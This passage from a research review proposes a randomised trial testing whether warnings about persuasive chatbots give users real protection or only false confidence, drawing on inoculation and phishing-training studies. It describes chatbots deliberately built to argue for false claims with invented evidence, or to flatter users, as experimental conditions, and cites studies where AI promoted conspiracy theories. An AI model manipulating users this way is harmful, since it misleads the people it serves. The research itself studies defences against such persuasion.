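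Belief in the set of rumours a person's lesson had not covered fell more, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. This may be because nobody had just read articles promoting those rumours. But all the rumours were false, so the result could reflect general distrust of fraud claims as well as better judgement.

A second benefit, higher trust in the national vote count, did not clearly last. Treated people's trust was 0.16 points higher than untreated people's before the election but only 0.08 points higher afterwards, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. After their candidate won, Republicans' trust jumped by several times the treatment's effect.

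The second survey repeated the questions but did not include a new attempt to persuade people. It shows that their changed beliefs lasted, but not that they could still resist persuasion. A voter who still rejected a rumour in mid-November might have accepted it after reading one more article, or after a few minutes with a chatbot arguing for it.

### Avoiding bad sources and resisting them

Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues tested whether inoculation changes that choice. Half of their 3,007 American participants read an inoculation about "fake experts", people presented as authorities on subjects they know little about. Participants then saw sets of four headlines about climate change or genetically modified food and said which one they would click.

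The share of people choosing a headline with reliable experts rose from 63.6% to 73.4% for climate change and from 57.3% to 61.3% for modified food, or about 0.25 and 0.09 standard deviations by a standard conversion. The gains came almost entirely from people avoiding unreliable headlines. Inoculated people also became slightly less interested in an honest headline in which 90 Nobel laureates vouched for modified food, perhaps because it looked like another case of fake experts.

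The avoidance is the opposite of exposure compensation, but participants were only stating their intentions about sample headlines, minutes after the lesson. Chun and colleagues call for tests in search engines and social media feeds, where people choose among far more material. There is some evidence from YouTube, where the video that Maertens and colleagues studied ran as an advertisement to more than 5 million users. It helped viewers detect misleading headlines for at least a day, but this result again concerns detection, not persuasion.

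Chun and colleagues did measure persuasion in the next part of their experiment. Everyone read a misleading article with fake experts, about either climate change or modified food. On a four-point scale, the climate article made beliefs less accurate by 0.087 points among people without the inoculation and 0.054 among people with it. For modified food, the figures were 0.115 and 0.064.

These results give an *R* of about 0.4 for each subject, but the intervals range from a boomerang effect to complete protection. The paper's full title adds that inoculation "fails to neutralize misinformation", which is accurate because the articles still influenced inoculated people. However, the experiment was too imprecise to show whether inoculation gave any protection.

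At the end of the experiment, 93% of inoculated participants could name the fake-expert tactic, but an article using that tactic had still shifted their average beliefs. A comprehension check like this is a poor test of whether a warning works, and passing one could easily convince people that they are safe.

### Imitation attacks at work

Workplace phishing training comes closest to a case in which people face real attacks after a lesson. Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. Many employers send harmless imitations and show anyone who falls for one a training page on how to spot them. The imitations arrive unannounced during ordinary work, and software records what people do.

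Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. A random half saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), while the untrained half clicked on about 5.2% (3,087). Trained employees also took dangerous actions, such as entering their passwords, more often (2,730 times against 2,155). This is a boomerang effect in real behaviour, which is rare in research on inoculation.

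Later experiments did not reproduce the earlier result. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues randomly assigned 19,789 employees of a Californian health system to one of four kinds of training page or to none. Across ten fake phishing emails sent over eight months, an average of 12.0% of trained employees clicked, compared with 13.8% of untrained employees. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about employees' Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of them, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%.

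*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from training in a six-week experiment with 4,554 employees. Among people who fell for at least one of three phishing emails, 7.9% of those without training fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page. A warning email worked about as well (1.5%), even though it taught nothing and only told people that another failure would mean compulsory training.

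Lain and Jost's team concluded that the training helped by reminding people of the threat. This may also explain why the 15-month experiment found no benefit. Its emails came about two months apart on average, so a reminder could have worn off before the next email arrived. But a faded reminder doesn't explain why trained employees clicked more.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether the protection from a compulsory annual security course faded over time. Employees who had finished the course within the past month clicked phishing links about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. The course probably gave very little protection to begin with, although protection that never faded would produce the same result.

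The benefit of the training pages in the health system converts to about 0.06 standard deviations, while the same-day effects that Maertens and colleagues measured ranged from 0.30 to 0.78. The lessons and outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison, but attention probably accounts for part of the gap. Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to read what they see, whereas employees in the health system closed more than half of the training pages within 10 seconds and completed only 24% of them. If a chatbot notice halves persuasion among people who read it, and only a quarter of users read it, persuasion falls by one-eighth on average.

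Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better than training. In the 15-month experiment, employees clicked on about 10.1% of emails without a warning and 3.6% of those with a short note that the email looked suspicious. A longer note that listed the reasons did no better. But the company added these notes only to its imitation emails, so employees could learn that a note always meant a fake. A chatbot warning that also appeared on honest replies would lose this advantage.

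### Whether phishing training made people feel too safe

Lain and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a "false sense of security" might explain the extra clicks among trained employees. They inferred this from a questionnaire they sent to 1,000 employees after the experiment, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails".

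That hints at false confidence but falls well short of measuring it. The researchers had no earlier answers to compare, and they could not ask employees who never saw the page how it made them feel. The replies were also anonymous, so nobody could check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked.

The answers partly reflect trust in the employer's defences, which is different from perceived immunity. Someone can feel safe at work while doubting their own ability to spot a fake. Chatbot users could similarly feel safe if they took a notice as a sign that the company had the problem under control.

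Interviews in the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues support this reading. Some of the 25 volunteers thought the training page was a security feature that had blocked a real attack. One person who had failed two of the three tests said they had never received a real phishing email at work. The researchers describe this as overconfidence, but their sample was too small and selective to show that training caused it.

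In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) inferred confidence from behaviour alone. They analysed 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. After clicking and seeing the training page, employees were between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next imitation phishing email. The range is wide because the researchers could not fully separate the effect of a click from some people's general tendency to click.

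People who engaged with the training page were also more likely to click again than people who dismissed it, which Hydari and colleagues call consistent with "emboldening". Employees may have learned that clicking has no consequences. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so we can't tell what would have happened without one, and nobody asked these employees how safe they felt. The page's design also seemed to matter. The increase in later clicks fell to about 0.1 points when the page used appeals to emotion or simple rules of thumb and included a call to report suspicious emails.

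## Designing a trial that can detect false confidence

No registered or running trial appears to measure both how much people expect a chatbot to change their opinions and how much it actually does. The closest published trial, by Fan and colleagues, did not ask people to predict how much their own opinions would change. The full trial described here would need about 15,600 people. A smaller version would need about 5,500, which is enough to answer the main question.

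### Four treatments and three chatbots

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four treatments:

- an unrelated task, such as a short lesson on reading maps
- a general warning that chatbots may try to persuade people
- the same warning plus refutations of common tactics, such as listing only the facts that favour one side
- the same warning plus a demonstration, in which people discuss a minor subject with a persuasive chatbot and then learn how far it moved the average person

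The last two treatments each add one element to the general warning, so the trial can show what that element contributes. The unrelated task should take about as long as the others and should not mention AI, because a control group that has become warier of AI makes a warning look less effective than it is. In Fan and colleagues' trial, the control group's video about the history of AI lowered trust in AI from 4.91 to 4.54 out of 7. The lesson lowered it by a similar amount, from 5.13 to 4.70.

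*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI's failures because only learning about them protects people less. That is a reason to include the demonstration, but the paper is conceptual and did not test the idea on chatbot users.

The refutations should come with a reminder that a claim can be true even if someone uses a persuasion tactic to promote it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested lessons with and without this reminder. When an AI model simulated American adults, a lesson on tactics alone lowered simulated belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 out of 7, and adding the reminder reversed the drop. Among 749 real people, neither version lowered belief in true claims. The reminder may therefore be unnecessary for people, but it adds only one sentence to the lesson.

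The trial then randomly assigns each participant in each treatment group to one of three chatbots. One argues for a false or poorly supported claim and may invent evidence, one argues accurately for the view the evidence supports, and one agrees with whatever the participant thinks. The topics should be questions on which experts largely agree but many people are unsure, such as the effects of rent control.

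The misleading and accurate chatbots should be about equally persuasive to unwarned people, because a warning can remove more points from a stronger persuader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using participants who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Requiring the misleading chatbot to use only accurate claims would be kinder to participants but could make the two chatbots unequal. In a later experiment, that rule cut the misleading chatbot's effect to 4.6 points, while the debunking chatbot still lowered belief by 11.

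A quiz can't replace the accurate chatbot as a test of discernment. In the trial of the barking cartoon dog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues also gave people a misinformation test, and scores had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often people followed the chatbot.

### What participants do, in order

1. They rate the topic from 0 to 100 on several questions, which the researchers average. They also answer questions about general confidence and trust in AI, because a treatment could change those answers if they came later.
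2. They complete their treatment.
3. A random half predict how far a chatbot will move them.
4. They talk to the chatbot for at least six exchanges, so that everyone gets a similar amount of persuasion.
5. They rate the topic again.
6. They make a choice that costs them money.
7. They estimate how far the conversation moved them.
8. A month later, they repeat steps 1 and 3 to 7 on a new topic, and this time they decide how long to talk.

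A choice that costs participants money tests whether they act on the opinions they report. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) included one in its policy experiments, part of a study of 10,101 people. American participants could give up some of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. The group always shared the participant's final opinion, so donations showed how strongly people held their view, but not which view they held. A better design would let people keep the bonus or give it to a real organisation on either side. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so researchers should recruit in the country where the warning will appear.

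Participants estimate their own shift after making the choice, so that the estimate can't influence the choice. These estimates can't replace the measured shift, because people may not notice that their answers have changed. In an experiment with 965 students, many whose answers had changed reported that their opinions had not (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*). But the estimates can show whether warned people are better at noticing influence after it has happened.

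In the repeat session, people should receive the same pay however long they talk and be free to leave before sending a message. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave only after the second turn, which still forces some exposure. A study by Fan and colleagues offers one hint that exposure compensation is real. It set no minimum length for conversations with a hotel chatbot, and people who had taken the lesson spent about a third longer with it than the control group did. They may have stayed longer because they felt safer, or because they were checking the hotels more carefully.

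The main analysis of the repeat session should include everyone who attends, even those who leave the chat immediately. Comparing their final opinions measures the combined effect of resistance and extra contact, so the researchers don't have to assume that every minute of conversation changes opinions equally.

### Why only half should predict

Researchers could word the prediction question as "If the chatbot tried to mislead you about this topic, how many points would you move towards its side?" They could also ask how much further participants would move towards their own view if the chatbot agreed with them. Either question comes close to warning participants, which would bias the results most in the control group, which is meant to receive no warning.

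In this invented example, the question makes unwarned people more resistant but adds nothing for people who have already read a warning.

| | Actual shift, not asked | Actual shift, asked | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Warned | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the researchers asked everyone, they would find that the warning added 2 points of protection and 3 points of confidence, and would report false confidence. Among people who weren't asked, the warning adds 4 points of protection, so the added confidence is justified.

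Asking only a random half of participants to predict their shift solves the problem because the two halves are alike on average. Comparing the asked half's average prediction with the other half's average actual shift gives the confidence gap *G* for each group, though not for each person.

The preregistration should fix which half supplies each number, rather than let researchers combine the halves if a test finds no significant effect of asking. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, studied a similar practice in experiments that give each person two treatments in turn. Researchers often test whether the first treatment affected responses to the second, then pool the data if the test finds nothing. The resulting confidence intervals are usually too narrow, partly because the test is weak and misses real effects.

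A pilot should also check how many unwarned people predict that their views won't change at all. If most do, a warning can hardly lower the average prediction, and the trial will need another question, such as how sure people are that their views won't change.

### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

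The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the researchers want to detect a 2-point difference, about what Orchinik and Rand's notice achieved, and ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 20. This is a *d* of 0.1, and *n* is 2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 4, or about 1,570.

Measuring opinions before the trial reduces the sample needed, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from differences that already existed. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the required sample to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of its original size. Each group then needs about 565 people.

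Some researchers avoid asking the same question twice because they fear it changes the result. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such bias. Jordan and colleagues tested this again with 13,163 people and found that asking twice shrank effects slightly, but they still recommend it for most experiments because the gain in precision usually outweighs the shrinkage.

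Measuring discernment requires a larger sample. The trial must show that a warning reduces the misleading chatbot's influence more than the accurate one's. This difference between two differences is called an interaction. The trial needs four groups instead of two, and each must be twice as large because all four add random error. Detecting an interaction of 2 points therefore takes four times as many people, about 4,520 instead of 1,130. If the warning also removed some of the accurate chatbot's influence, so that the interaction was only 1 point, the total would be about 18,100.

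The table shows the size of each group after adjusting for first ratings. It assumes that predictions have a standard deviation of 8 points.

| What the trial should detect | Whose actual shifts count | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reduces the misleading chatbot's influence by 2 points | The half not asked | 1,130 |
| The reduction is 2 points larger for the misleading chatbot than for the accurate one | Everyone | 1,130 |
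| The warning changes the accurate chatbot's influence by less than 2 points | The half not asked | 1,230 |
| Added confidence exceeds added protection by 2 points | The half not asked | 1,300 |

The last figure would be higher if people knew which chatbot they were about to talk to. Because they don't, the researchers can combine predictions across all three chatbots. The discernment comparison can include everyone, because asking people for predictions would bias it only if doing so changed the warning's effect more for one chatbot than for the other. The researchers should still report the result separately for the half who weren't asked.

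Twelve groups of 1,300 require 15,600 people. Comparing three warnings with the control also raises the risk of a false positive. The researchers can name one main comparison in advance, or apply a stricter significance threshold to all three and recruit about a third more people.

If that is too expensive, dropping groups is better than shrinking them. A trial with only the unrelated task and the refutations, each crossed with the misleading and accurate chatbots, needs about 1,380 people per group, or 5,500 in all. In either version, the costly choice should be a secondary outcome, because detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share choosing the chatbot's side takes about 1,560 people per group, and there is no earlier choice to adjust for.

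### Showing that something did not change

To claim that a warning had no effect, researchers need an equivalence test, similar to the rule that Ibrahim and colleagues set for their banners. If the smallest effect that would matter is 2 points in either direction, the whole 90% interval must lie between −2 and 2. An interval from −0.5 to 1.5 would pass, but one from −0.5 to 3 would be inconclusive.

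Guo and colleagues used a preregistered bound of 0.3 standard deviations to conclude that their lesson left belief in true claims unchanged. In the trial proposed here, that bound would be 6 points, so a warning could remove 5 points of an accurate chatbot's influence and still pass as harmless. A bound of 2 points is more sensible when the hoped-for benefit is also about 2 points.

When Costello and colleagues report a null result, they take the larger end of the 95% interval as the bound, so readers can apply their own standard. The persuasive effects of their two chatbots differed by 1.5 points, with an interval from −0.95 to 4.01. The data therefore support the claim that the effects were within about 4 points of each other, but not that they were equal.

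Researchers can detect false confidence by testing whether predicted shifts fell by more points than actual shifts did. They don't need to prove that resistance stayed the same, and the test would also catch Treatment B from the earlier worked example.

### Guessing the aim, dropping out and drifting back

Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may try to provide it. In five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants, Mummolo and Peterson told a randomly chosen group the purpose of the study, but this did not change the results, according to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026). However, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects and found that cues about the hypothesis moved answers towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. In similar future studies, the effect could plausibly range from −0.46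 to 0.89. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20, the average is about 4 points, twice the effect this trial is designed to detect.

Researchers can make the hypothesis harder to guess by describing the study truthfully but broadly, for example as research on how people use AI to learn about policy. At the end, they can ask participants what they thought the study was about. They shouldn't exclude those who guessed correctly, because warned participants will do so more often and removing them would make the groups less alike. A better check is to tell an extra random group the hypothesis before the final rating and see how much its answers change.

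Dropout after assignment can also make the groups differ. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, 7.9% of the control group failed to finish, compared with 10.3% of people who saw the general warning and 11.6% of those who also learned which side the chatbot would take. If the extra dropouts in that last group would have moved 20 points more than those who stayed, the warning would look about 0.8 points more effective than it was.

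To limit bias from missing participants, the researchers can run attention checks before assignment and still ask people who abandon the conversation for a final rating. They should also report how the result would change if the missing people had been unusually easy or hard to persuade.

Regression to the mean is easier to prevent. The evidence on each topic, not the participant's first answer, determines which side the misleading and accurate chatbots take. If the researchers want participants who are unsure, they should select them with one rating and use a new rating as the starting point, so that most of the drift happens before the trial begins. The flattering chatbot's side depends on the participant's opinion, so drift towards the middle will make flattery look weaker than it is, though about equally in warned and unwarned groups.

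### Deceiving people and putting it right

The trial has to hide the chatbots' instructions, since disclosing them would warn the control group. Athabasca University's *Principle E* quotes the American Psychological Association's 1982 conditions for deception. Under these conditions, researchers must decide whether the study's value justifies deception, look for a method that avoids it, and explain it to participants as soon as possible.

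In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and would be fully explained later. This is fairer to participants, but it also puts them slightly on guard, so every group should receive the same wording.

The explanation matters because participants in a persuasion trial are unlikely to discover by themselves that a chatbot misled them. In Jones and colleagues' study, people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Without feedback on the correct answers, they followed the AI 48% of the time if it had always been wrong and 38% of the time if it had always been right.

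Corrections can reverse the effect of AI persuasion. After Costello and colleagues' chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

A good correction also shows people that a chatbot fooled them, which could spoil the session a month later. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a rule that allows researchers to delay an explanation for scientific reasons, provided they monitor participants and prevent harm. A reasonable compromise is to correct the false claims on the same day but explain the treatments only after the second session. The trial should avoid topics such as medicines and personal finances, where a month of partial ignorance could do harm.

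An extra group could receive its treatment on the first day and have its first conversation a month later. This would show how long protection lasts in people who haven't had a correction.

Researchers should give the full explanation to every participant, including those who drop out. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood it. Researchers should also tell people who talked to the flattering chatbot that its agreement was not a real judgement, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

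### From results to a decision

In the table below, "resistance" means resistance to the misleading chatbot, and "confidence up" means treated people predicted smaller shifts. "Discernment up" means the treatment reduced the misleading chatbot's influence more than the accurate one's, or made people more receptive to the accurate one. "Flat" means the result passed an equivalence test. If an outcome is neither up nor flat, the trial was too small to draw a conclusion about it.

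Designers should apply the table to both the first session and the repeat, since a treatment can pass at first and fail a month later. They should judge resistance to flattery separately and withdraw any treatment that causes a boomerang effect, whatever its other results.

| Resistance | Confidence | Discernment | Verdict | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The treatment works. Confidence is justified unless it rose by more points than protection did. | Use it. If confidence rose too far, tell people how much chatbots still move those who have had the treatment. |
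| Up | Up | Flat | People are more cautious in general and may mistake this for skill. | Use it only on chatbots built to persuade. Add honest examples, with feedback on wrong rejections. |
| Up | Flat | Up | The treatment protects people without making them feel safer. | Use it widely. |
| Up | Flat | Flat | People are more cautious in general, without false confidence. | Use it only on chatbots built to persuade. |
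| Flat | Up | Up | People learn more from accurate AI but wrongly feel protected from misleading AI. | Keep the advice on recognising good evidence. Remove anything that suggests protection, then test again. |
| Flat | Up | Flat | The treatment creates false confidence and has no benefit. | Withdraw it. |
| Flat | Flat | Up | People learn more from accurate AI but are no harder to mislead. | Offer it as advice on using AI, not as protection. Add refutations and test again. |
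| Flat | Flat | Flat | The treatment does nothing measurable. | Drop it, and put the effort into changing how the chatbot behaves. |
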